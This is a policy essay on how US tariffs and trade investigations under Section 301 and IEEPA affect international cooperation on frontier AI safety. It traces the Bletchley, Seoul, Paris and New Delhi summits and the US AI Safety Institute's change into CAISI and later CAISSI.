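# US trade coercion and international cooperation on frontier AI safety

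## AI safety cooperation before 2025 and the tools of US trade pressure

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose risks researchers understand least. In 2023 a group of governments began working together on those risks. They issued joint statements, set up public bodies to test models and persuaded the leading companies to make safety promises. The United States helped lead this work until the end of 2024. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has dropped the language of AI safety and opposed global rules on AI. It has also used tariffs, trade investigations and visa bans against other countries' digital rules, which include taxes on digital services and laws on online platforms, data and AI.

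Trade coercion occurs when a government threatens or imposes tariffs or other economic costs to make another government change a policy. US trade coercion may make a binding agreement on severe AI risks less likely, because it puts pressure on the partners Washington would need. Alternatively, the tariffs and the US retreat from AI safety may both stem from a dislike of regulating American technology companies, in which case ending the tariffs would do little to make an agreement more likely. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what governments had agreed before 2025 and what the trade tools can and cannot do.

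### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intended it. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. The declaration set no limits on models, included no deadlines and created no monitoring body.

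On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, went a little further and joined several leading AI companies in backing a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States each announced a national AI safety institute that week.

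South Korea and Britain hosted the follow-up in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and said they wanted their safety institutes to work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards common thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model would significantly help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. China had joined the Bletchley declaration but did not join the ministers' statement.

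The most specific promises at the Seoul summit came from companies. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish, before the next summit in France, how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and governments gained no power to inspect the companies or fine them.

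None of these commitments was binding on governments or companies. The network of safety institutes that some of the governments founded in November 2024 created no binding obligations either.

### What a binding agreement would need

An international agreement is binding when the states that join it take on obligations under international law. The wording usually shows whether it is binding: parties to a treaty "shall" do something, while signatories of a declaration "resolve" or "intend" to. A government that ignores a declaration loses some credibility, but one that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong. The other parties can then demand a remedy and sometimes suspend their own duties.

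An agreement on frontier AI might create duties to test models before release, to warn other governments of serious incidents, or to stay below an agreed limit on what developers may train. Such duties can be legally binding even if nobody can check compliance. But governments are unlikely to accept a duty they can't check in others if it requires them to give up a military or commercial advantage, so a serious agreement would need some form of verification. Verification is difficult for AI because a trained model is a set of files that a developer can copy and move, and because inspectors who look closely enough to learn something useful may also learn trade or state secrets. What governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul did not address verification, since it included no duties to verify.

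The United States faces a further hurdle at home, because its constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, which is 67 votes when all 100 take part. Neither party usually holds close to that many seats. In December 2012 the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities failed in the Senate even though senators voted 61 to 38 for it. Without a two-thirds vote, Congress can still approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it has done for trade agreements, and a president can conclude some agreements on his own authority. Agreements made on the president's authority alone are quick to conclude, but the next president can usually drop them just as quickly.

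One binding text on AI existed by the end of 2024, a Council of Europe convention that the United States had signed but not ratified. It deals with human rights and democracy rather than limits on frontier models.

### From investigation to tariff under Section 301

The main legal tool of US trade pressure in late 2026 is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It is administered by the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), headed by the president's trade negotiator, currently Jamieson Greer. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *USTR Proposes New Tariffs Following Section 301 Investigations Into Manufacturing Overcapacity* (2026) that Section 301 covers a foreign government's practice if it is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory, and burdens or restricts US commerce. Under the statute, a practice can be unreasonable without breaking any trade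 agreement, as long as USTR finds it unfair. A tax or a competition ruling could meet that test, and so in principle could an AI safety law.

In the largest current cases, USTR (2026) opened investigations on 11 March 2026 into manufacturing overcapacity in 16 economies. No company had to file a complaint, because USTR can start a case itself. It took written comments from 17 March to 15 April, heard nearly 140 witnesses in May and received 1,070 comments in all. The statute allows 12 months for a finding (Cassidy Levy Kent, *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries*, 2026), and USTR took a little over eight. On 25 November USTR (2026) found against 14 of the 16 economies and published a separate report on each. The cases against Mexico and Norway remain open.

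Importers pay nothing extra when USTR makes a finding. USTR has proposed tariffs, is taking comments on them until 5 January 2027, and will begin a hearing on 25 January. It will set the final rates only after the hearing. Once it decides to act, it must do so within 30 days, although it can extend that period, according to White & Case's *USTR initiates Section 301 investigations of 16 US trade partners* (2026). The other government can bargain during the months between a finding and a tariff.

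### The emergency tariffs and the Supreme Court

In 2025 the administration relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president control certain economic transactions after declaring a national emergency. President Trump used it to impose what he called reciprocal tariffs on most trading partners without an investigation or a hearing, and he could change the rates at will. The EU's announced rate was 20 percent in April 2025 and 30 percent in July, according to *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion* in Korea JoongAng Daily. Japan and South Korea learned on 7 July that they would face 25 percent. All three then negotiated their rates down to 15 percent. South Korea's concessions included a pledge to invest $350 billion in the United States.

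The Supreme Court ended this in February 2026, when it ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA gives the president no authority to impose tariffs. The administration had to rescind its IEEPA tariffs on 24 February. The ruling covered only that statute and left other tariff laws in place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in his dissent, quoted by the law firm Hunton (2026), that the decision "might not substantially constrain a President's ability to order tariffs going forward".

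So far he has been right. The administration first imposed temporary tariffs, due to expire on 24 July, under Section 122 of the Trade Act. Greer hoped to finish the new Section 301 cases before then, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 301 investigations structural excess capacity and production in manufacturing sectors* (2026). Thompson Hine's *USTR initiates Section 301 investigations into the acts policies practices* (2026) reports that, before launching the cases, USTR said such cases would address many of the concerns behind the reciprocal tariffs.

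USTR had one set of cases ready in July. It found that 60 economies had failed to ban imports made with forced labour, or to enforce such bans, and it imposed tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent on their goods. Importers have challenged these tariffs at the US Court of International Trade. A three-judge panel heard the case on 30 September and had not ruled by late November, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). The plaintiffs argue, among other things, that USTR covered all 60 economies in a single notice and made no findings about any particular country.

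USTR has avoided that weakness in the overcapacity cases by writing 14 notices and 14 reports. Steptoe expects the new tariffs to be harder to overturn than the old ones, both for this reason and because Section 301 expressly authorises tariffs (*USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity*, 2026).

The move from IEEPA to Section 301 affects US coercion over digital rules. Under IEEPA, the president could respond to a new tax or a fine on an American company by threatening tariffs, which he could impose within days. Under Section 301, USTR must first investigate the practice it objects to and build a record. This takes months, but foreign governments have less reason to hope that a court will strike down the resulting tariffs.

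### The proposals of 25 November 2026

In these cases, USTR objects to "structural excess capacity", meaning factories and output that government policy keeps above what a market would support. The practices it objects to include industrial planning, cheap state lending, weak labour protection and barriers to imports (National Law Review, 2026). Hunton estimates that the 14 economies account for about 65 percent of GDP outside the United States. The tariffs would apply to nearly all their goods, not only to the industries that USTR studied.

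Rates for four of them, from the tables that Crowell & Moring and Hunton have compiled, are as follows.

| Economy | Former IEEPA rate | Proposed rate | Alternative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15% | 15% | up to 20% if USTR finds commitments unsatisfactory |
| Japan | 15% | up to 15% | up to 20% if USTR finds commitments unsatisfactory |
| South Korea | 15% | up to 15% | up to 25% if USTR finds commitments unsatisfactory |
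| Singapore | 10% | up to 20% | 10% if it reaches a trade agreement |

The EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all adopted the Seoul Declaration, so they are some of Washington's closest former partners in AI safety. The EU, Japan and South Korea already have trade deals with the Trump administration, and the proposal applies the tariff rate in those deals while keeping a higher rate in reserve. Singapore has not concluded one of the administration's new reciprocal trade agreements. It faces the high rate now but could earn a lower one. USTR has not explained why South Korea's reserve rate is five points higher than that of Japan and the EU.

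The headline figures overstate the immediate change because they include the forced-labour tariffs. Korean goods that already pay 12.5 percent would pay at most 2.5 points more, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). At the reserve rate of 25 percent, they would pay up to 12.5 points more. For the EU, Japan and South Korea, the figures also include ordinary customs duties. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) gives the example of a European product with a 5 percent customs duty and a 5 percent forced-labour tariff, which would pay another 5 percent to reach 15 percent. Singapore's goods would pay ordinary duties on top of the headline rate. An agreement would be worth a lot to Singapore because the 10 percent on offer is below the 12.5 percent its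 goods already pay under the forced-labour action.

Most of the law firms read the proposals this way. Crowell & Moring is more careful and points out that the notices contain no formula for the subtraction. For every economy except China, the new duties would not apply to cars, steel, semiconductors and other goods that already carry tariffs under Section 232, a national-security provision.

None of this explicitly concerns digital rules. AI comes up in the Korean case only because USTR objects that South Korea is expanding its production of memory chips to profit from AI demand and may flood the market. But the condition attached to the higher rates could bring digital rules in. Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) reports, economy by economy, that the rate could rise if USTR finds "ongoing consultations and existing commitments"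 unsatisfactory. Several of the trade deals that contain those commitments also have digital clauses. If USTR counted those clauses among the commitments, a dispute over a platform law could raise the tariff on European or Korean goods.

There is no good evidence that "existing commitments" includes digital ones. Neither Kelley Drye nor Crowell & Moring mentions digital commitments in its account of the notices, and Korea JoongAng Daily treats the condition as leverage over Seoul's investment pledges. The closest USTR has come to a hint is its request for comments on how far existing trade agreements deal with overcapacity, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney report in *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026). That suggests USTR will make a judgement about overcapacity. The statute supports the same reading, because it authorises action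 to end the practice that USTR investigated, and a rate increase over a digital tax would be easier to challenge in court. Still, the phrase is loose and Greer would interpret it, so a government weighing a new digital law in early 2027 cannot be sure that the law would not count against it.

The European Commission has rejected the finding. Its spokesperson said that Europe suffers from overcapacity elsewhere rather than causing it, regretted the lack of joint action, and insisted that any new measure stay within the agreed 15 percent, according to Report's *EU rejects US claim that Europe contributes to industrial overcapacity* (2026). Gundermann's *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the tariffs will hurt American efforts to solve the global problem. USTR seems to think that pressure and cooperation can go together,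 since it has also asked for comments on whether to explore an agreement on overcapacity among several countries. This dispute is about factories, but cooperation on AI safety raises the same question of whether a government can penalise its partners and still get their help with a shared problem.

### Taxes, platform rules and AI safety rules

When considering AI safety, it is better to distinguish three kinds of foreign digital rules, though American officials often complain about them as if they were one.

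Digital services taxes are charges on the revenue that large companies earn in a country from online advertising, marketplaces and similar services. They have no bearing on how safe an AI model is. France's 3 percent tax is the best known. The revenue thresholds are high, so American companies pay much of the money. The first Trump administration opened a Section 301 case against the French tax in 2019 and found it discriminatory, and in February 2025 Trump told USTR to consider reviving such cases.

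Platform rules govern how large online companies compete, handle personal data and deal with harmful content. South Korea is an example of how US pressure over these rules works. In *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026) want American policymakers to demand fairer treatment of American companies. They calculate that the Korean competition authority's average fine on an American company between 2016 and 2025 was 21 times its average fine on a Korean one. This figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because it falls to three times when they leave out cases about abuse of a dominant position, and even that gap could reflect the size of the companies or the seriousness of their conduct.

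A second Korean dispute concerns Coupang, an online retailer listed in the United States that suffered a massive leak of customer data in South Korea. According to The Korea Times' *Korea, US share need to 'stably' manage Coupang issue* (2026), a House committee report and a White House official called the Korean investigations of the leak "discriminatory", and in July 2026 South Korea's ambassador told reporters that the two governments needed to keep the matter from burdening their relations.

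AI safety rules require developers of AI models to assess and test for severe risks, secure their models against theft and report serious incidents. The main example is the part of the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. Only rules of this kind overlap with what governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, and a binding agreement would probably require its members to pass similar rules.

Most US trade pressure has targeted taxes and platform rules. None of the Section 301 cases described here was about an AI safety rule, and the main American complaint about such a rule concerns the EU's code of practice, a voluntary text that shows developers how to comply with the AI Act. A country that gives up a digital services tax under threat of tariffs can keep testing frontier models as before. But the companies that pay these taxes and fight the platform cases include Google, Meta and Microsoft,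 which also develop frontier models. A promise in a trade deal not to discriminate against American digital companies could be broad enough to cover an AI safety law that applies mostly to them.

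## The Paris summit of February 2025

France hosted the third summit in the Bletchley series in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The first had been called the AI Safety Summit, and the French called theirs the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance explained the three-week-old Trump administration's AI policy to other governments there, in his first speech abroad, and the United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Many people took the speech and the refusal together as an American rejection of AI safety cooperation, though the speech is much stronger evidence of that than the refusal.

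### What Vance argued

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that conferences on new technology were often too risk-averse, and that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations.

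Vance then said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that the United States wanted to be the partner of choice for other countries. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it should help workers rather than replace them. America wanted to work with everyone in the room, he said, but this required international rules that encouraged AI development instead of strangling it.

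About a third of the way through his speech, Vance invited other governments to copy the American approach, then warned them against "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. He said the administration was troubled by reports that some were considering this, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He gave two EU laws as examples. He said the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, forced companies to police "so-called misinformation". He said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, left smaller firms with endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users. He did not mention the EU's AI Act, although its first provisions had started to apply nine days earlier.

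After discussing energy, Vance returned to safety and said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He said the most aggressive demands for regulation very often came from companies that already dominated the market. When a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent.

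The dangers from AI that Vance described came from hostile governments. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to work with allies to stop adversaries from gaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Near the end he said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". He did not discuss harm that a model's developers never intended, which governments had also worried about at Bletchley.

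### One argument against two kinds of rules

Vance linked his complaint about AI safety rules to his complaint about foreign digital rules. After describing how the United States would avoid an overly cautious regime for AI, he turned directly to the treatment of American technology companies abroad and said they already knew what onerous international rules were like. So he was using two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, as evidence of what AI regulation would do.

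The strongest version of the argument is that nobody yet knows which uses of AI will prove valuable or which risks will prove serious, so rules written today will fix early guesses in law. Compliance costs a large company little relative to its revenue but may put a start-up out of business. Large companies therefore have a reason to ask for rules, and "safety" is an appealing justification. Europe has already tried this approach with data and online content. In Vance's account, its data law drove small firms out of the market, and its content law went from protecting children to policing opinions. A government that takes the same approach to AI should expect the same results with a more important technology. Since the leading companies are American, most of the harm from other countries' mistakes would fall on the United States.

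Parts of this argument are persuasive, since fixed compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones and a company's request for regulation is a poor guide to the public interest. But on content rules, Vance was defending the same sort of incumbent that he distrusted on AI, because the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Frontier safety rules can also spare start-ups. The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it identifies mainly by the amount of computing power used in training, and few small firms can afford that much. A risk can also be real even if a company requests regulation out of self-interest.

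American supporters of the speech welcomed the change of subject. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary, European-style regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, thought it right to stop treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The Chamber is the country's biggest business lobby, so its approval counts slightly against the claim that established companies are the ones who want safety rules. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, read the speech as placing innovation above both regulation and international accords.

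The speech is good early evidence that the administration's trade policy on digital rules and its retreat from AI safety share a source. In it, one official objected to digital rules and to the focus on AI safety for the same reasons, before the administration had imposed any tariff over digital rules. The speech does not rule out the other explanation, that trade threats themselves damage cooperation, because a threat can do that whatever belief lies behind it.

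### The declaration

The summit's declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, was finished before Vance spoke. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classes the statement as a non-binding instrument and records that all EU member states had approved it by the evening of 6 February.

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full text of the statement. The signatories listed six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and international coordination. They announced a platform for AI projects in the public interest, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and repeated their support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces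 a note that limits the statement, as at earlier summits, to civil uses of AI.

The statement has one paragraph on safety, three sentences long. In it the signatories said that the benefits of AI depended on "Trust and Safety" and commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They also noted the voluntary commitments made at those summits and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. Elsewhere "safe" appears in lists of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The statement does not mention frontier models, weapons, loss of control over AI systems or the testing of models before release.

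The declaration was a step back from what governments had promised nine months earlier. It contains neither the common risk thresholds discussed at Seoul nor a plan for agreeing on them. Its signatories did not say which of the sixteen companies had published the safety frameworks due by the summit. They also did not mention the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio's team had published less than two weeks before.

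Bengio said afterwards that, given the science, leaders should take the risks of frontier models much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the chance to do so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity and wanted the next summit to pay more attention to security risks. Vance thought governments should be suspicious of companies like Amodei's, but Bengio is an academic and harder to dismiss on those grounds. Anyone can also check the complaint against the text.

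The list of signatories published in Canada has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and every EU member state signed. Climate Action later counted 61 countries, so a few probably joined after the summit. Of the ten countries whose leaders had adopted the Seoul Declaration, only the United States and Britain did not sign.

### Why two governments refused

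A British government spokesman said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. When asked whether Britain was following Washington, the prime minister's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons. Vance gave no reasons and did not mention the declaration in his speech.

The reasons for the US refusal to sign are easy to guess. On his first day in office, Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement and told federal agencies to end their diversity programmes. Three weeks later, he was unlikely to let his vice president sign a statement with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title. The statement also backs a UN role in AI governance, which US officials have since rejected repeatedly. Any of these objections would have been enough for a refusal, even without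 the statement's three sentences on safety.

The US refusal to sign is weak evidence that the country was rejecting safety cooperation, because signing would not have committed it to test a model, share a warning or accept a limit. The people most worried about severe risks thought the text was poor. Britain, which had started the summits, also declined to sign and cited a lack of substance on security as one reason. China signed without taking on any new duty on frontier AI.

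The administration's other actions that week are better evidence of the prospects for joint work on frontier risks than its decision not to sign the declaration. Vance told the governments that had founded the safety summits that he had not come to discuss safety, and Washington did not send the staff of its AI safety institute. The Associated Press (2025) described a three-way rift between an American hands-off approach, European regulation and state-backed expansion in China. If the United States had signed the declaration and Vance had given the same speech, the prospects for joint work would have been about as bad.

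### The memorandum of 21 February 2025

Vance had said what America would not accept, but not how it would respond. Ten days later, on 21 February, Trump set out a response in a memorandum to his trade and finance officials, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (White House, 2025). The Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed it on 26 February.

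The memorandum commits the administration to respond, with tariffs and other measures, when a foreign government uses taxes or regulation to impose a burden on American companies that meets one of three tests. The burden must be discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property to the foreign government or the domestic firms it favours. Trump gave his officials several tasks:

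- USTR was to decide whether to renew the Section 301 investigations, opened in 2019 and 2020, into the digital services taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom, and whether to act against Canada's tax and others.
- USTR and the Treasury and Commerce departments were to investigate whether any EU country or the United Kingdom pushed American companies to moderate content or to undermine free speech.
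- The Treasury was to look for discriminatory taxes that would justify using section 891 of the US tax code, which lets a president double the tax rates on a foreign country's citizens and companies.
- USTR was to set up a process through which American businesses could report foreign taxes and rules that harmed them.

None of this imposed a tariff. It told officials to look for grounds on which the president could impose one.

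The memorandum does not mention AI, but some of its wording could cover an AI safety law. Officials must consider foreign regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies, and a duty to delay the release of a dangerous model would do that. They must also consider any practice that could require a company to jeopardise its intellectual property. A law that let foreign inspectors examine a model closely might qualify, and a binding agreement with serious verification would need some form of inspection. The three tests considerably narrow the range of laws affected. A safety law that treated American and foreign developers alike would be hard to call discriminatory. The "disproportionate" test is looser, and the administration would apply it.

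The memorandum's inquiry into content moderation covers the kind of rule in the Digital Services Act that Vance had attacked in his speech. But the trade campaign began before the quarrel over AI. Trump's first administration had opened the tax investigations, and the memorandum added several tasks to a broad trade review that Trump had ordered on 20 January 2025. He would probably have issued a similar memorandum without the Paris summit.

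His choice of targets also had little to do with the declaration. France, Austria, Italy and Spain had signed it, while Britain and Turkey had not. Britain had taken the same side as the United States in Paris, yet ten days later it faced possible action over both its digital tax and its rules on online content. Britain's experience gave governments no reason to expect that agreeing with the United States on AI would protect them from pressure over their digital rules.

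### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, and this time the United States endorsed the declaration. The list of endorsers in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) includes the United States (number 86), the United Kingdom and China. The declaration came out on 21 February, a day later than expected (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). It began with 88 endorsers, and The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February.

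The Paris and New Delhi texts differ as follows.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | One paragraph, praising Bletchley and Seoul | Not mentioned; a section on "Secure and Trusted AI" |
| Global governance | Support for a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel | Not mentioned; cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
| Human rights | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
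| Environment | Sustainability is a main priority | Energy-efficient AI systems |
| Market concentration | To be avoided | Not mentioned |
| United States | Refused | Endorsed |
| United Kingdom | Refused | Endorsed |
| China | Signed | Endorsed |

The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "governance". Its endorsers recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also took note of several voluntary projects, including the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) treated the American endorsement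 as a sign of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures. That reading is generous, since the declaration contains no request for particular measures from companies and the endorsers did not repeat the promises that companies had made in Seoul.

The drafting history does not show that India removed safety and governance to get an American signature. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft dated 10 February that is almost identical to the final text and already lacks those words. The draft is marked as revised, so negotiators may have cut the words from an earlier version, or the words may never have been there. India had its own reasons to write about access to computing power, skills and economic growth, which matter more to most developing countries than the risks of models they do not build.

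The change of text shows that the Trump administration will join a broad international declaration on AI, even one that China has endorsed, if the declaration commits nobody to anything and leaves out the UN. We can't tell which of the Paris passages had been unacceptable, because the references to safety, the UN, human rights and sustainability were all dropped together. My best guess is that the administration objected more to the references to the UN and sustainability than to those on safety, because the Paris signatories had said so little about safety.

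Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration makes its explanation for not signing in Paris less convincing. The New Delhi text offers no more practical clarity on global governance than the Paris one, and it addresses security only briefly. Perhaps British officials thought that a declaration didn't need to be clear about governance if it made no claims about it. Or they may have cared more about Washington's position than their spokesman suggested.

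### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Geneva summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with AI for Good, an annual conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The Swiss government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work and plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

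NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that the Swiss have set two priorities, AI as a source of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Albert Rosti, a member of the Swiss government, also wants the summit to strengthen global AI governance through stable processes for international dialogue. This agenda would bring back two subjects that the New Delhi declaration left out. If the Swiss put both into a declaration, Washington's response would test its objections more clearly than Paris did, especially if the text dealt with frontier risks and gave the UN no new role.

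## The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Trump administration's instructions to its AI testing body are better evidence of what it wants from safety work than whether it signs a summit declaration, because signing requires little of a government, while the instructions determine what officials do from day to day. The body was founded under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies.

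### The institute under Biden

The institute could not demand access to a model or stop a release, so it relied on agreements with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their new models before and after release. It tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude jointly with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which dates the o1 report to 18 December 2024. The US institute also drafted guidelines to help developers prevent misuse of their models, and in November 2024 it founded an international network of similar bodies.

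On his first day in office, Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind much of this work. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. That same month, the administration kept the institute's staff away from the Paris summit.

### The mandate of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint poorly describes the old institute, which had no power to regulate or censor anyone. In Paris, Vance had made a similar complaint about safety rules.

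The announcement gives CAISI six functions. They compare with the institute's earlier work as follows.

| Work | Before June 2025 | Mandate of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Testing models | Severe risks of American models, partly in joint tests with Britain | National security risks, especially cyber, biological and chemical ones; comparisons of US and adversary systems; hidden flaws in adversaries' systems |
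| Guidance | Guidelines on reducing risks | Guidelines on security; help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| Work within government | Joint testing with other agencies | The same, with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| International work | Building a network of safety institutes | Opposing burdensome foreign regulation; securing US dominance of AI standards |

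Most of the domestic work continued. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating the safety and vulnerabilities of systems. The main restriction on testing is that CAISI must concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The announcement lists cyberattacks and help with weapons among these risks, but does not mention the loss of human control over an AI system, which was harder to demonstrate in 2025.

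Observers disagreed at the time about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the new centre as continuing the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The testing mission largely continued, as MacKenzie said, but Carvao was right about the international work, where the new instructions conflict with the old ones.

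### An instruction to oppose foreign rules

CAISI's sixth function is to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In late November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed the same six functions, changing "AI" to "SI" but keeping the words about foreign regulation.

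This matters because CAISI also tests models with America's allies. The European Union belongs to the international network, and its AI Office enforces the AI Act. Suppose European and American officials tried to agree on a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Developers might later have to pass that test to show that they comply with the Act. The American officials would have a technical interest in a good test, but also an instruction to resist burdensome rules. If they objected to part of the test, the Europeans could not easily tell whether they did so for technical reasons or because of the instruction. The Europeans might also hesitate to tell CAISI where they thought American models were failing, since Washington could use the information to argue against enforcement.

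The clause may do less damage than this. It covers only regulation that is "burdensome and unnecessary", and American officials could conclude from CAISI's own tests that a foreign rule was necessary. Most governments also expect their delegates to technical bodies to look after national companies. Neither NIST's announcements nor press accounts of CAISI describe its staff opposing a particular foreign law.

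Still, NIST has repeated the instruction in milder forms. It promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network. CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, listed five focus areas in March 2026, according to slides from NIST (2026). One was to shape the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI. Of the other four, two concerned security, one competition with China and one domestic adoption.

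The clause supports the view that the trade pressure and the retreat from AI safety have a common source, since the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name and took up the complaint about foreign regulation in the same announcement. It also shows how the dispute over digital rules could damage safety cooperation even without tariffs, by making partners less willing to trust the American testers.

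### The AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan favours light regulation and exports of American technology, but it also gave CAISI work similar to the old institute's. CAISI was to join developers in testing their frontier models for national security risks. It was also to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party messages, which had little to do with safety as discussed at the Bletchley summit.

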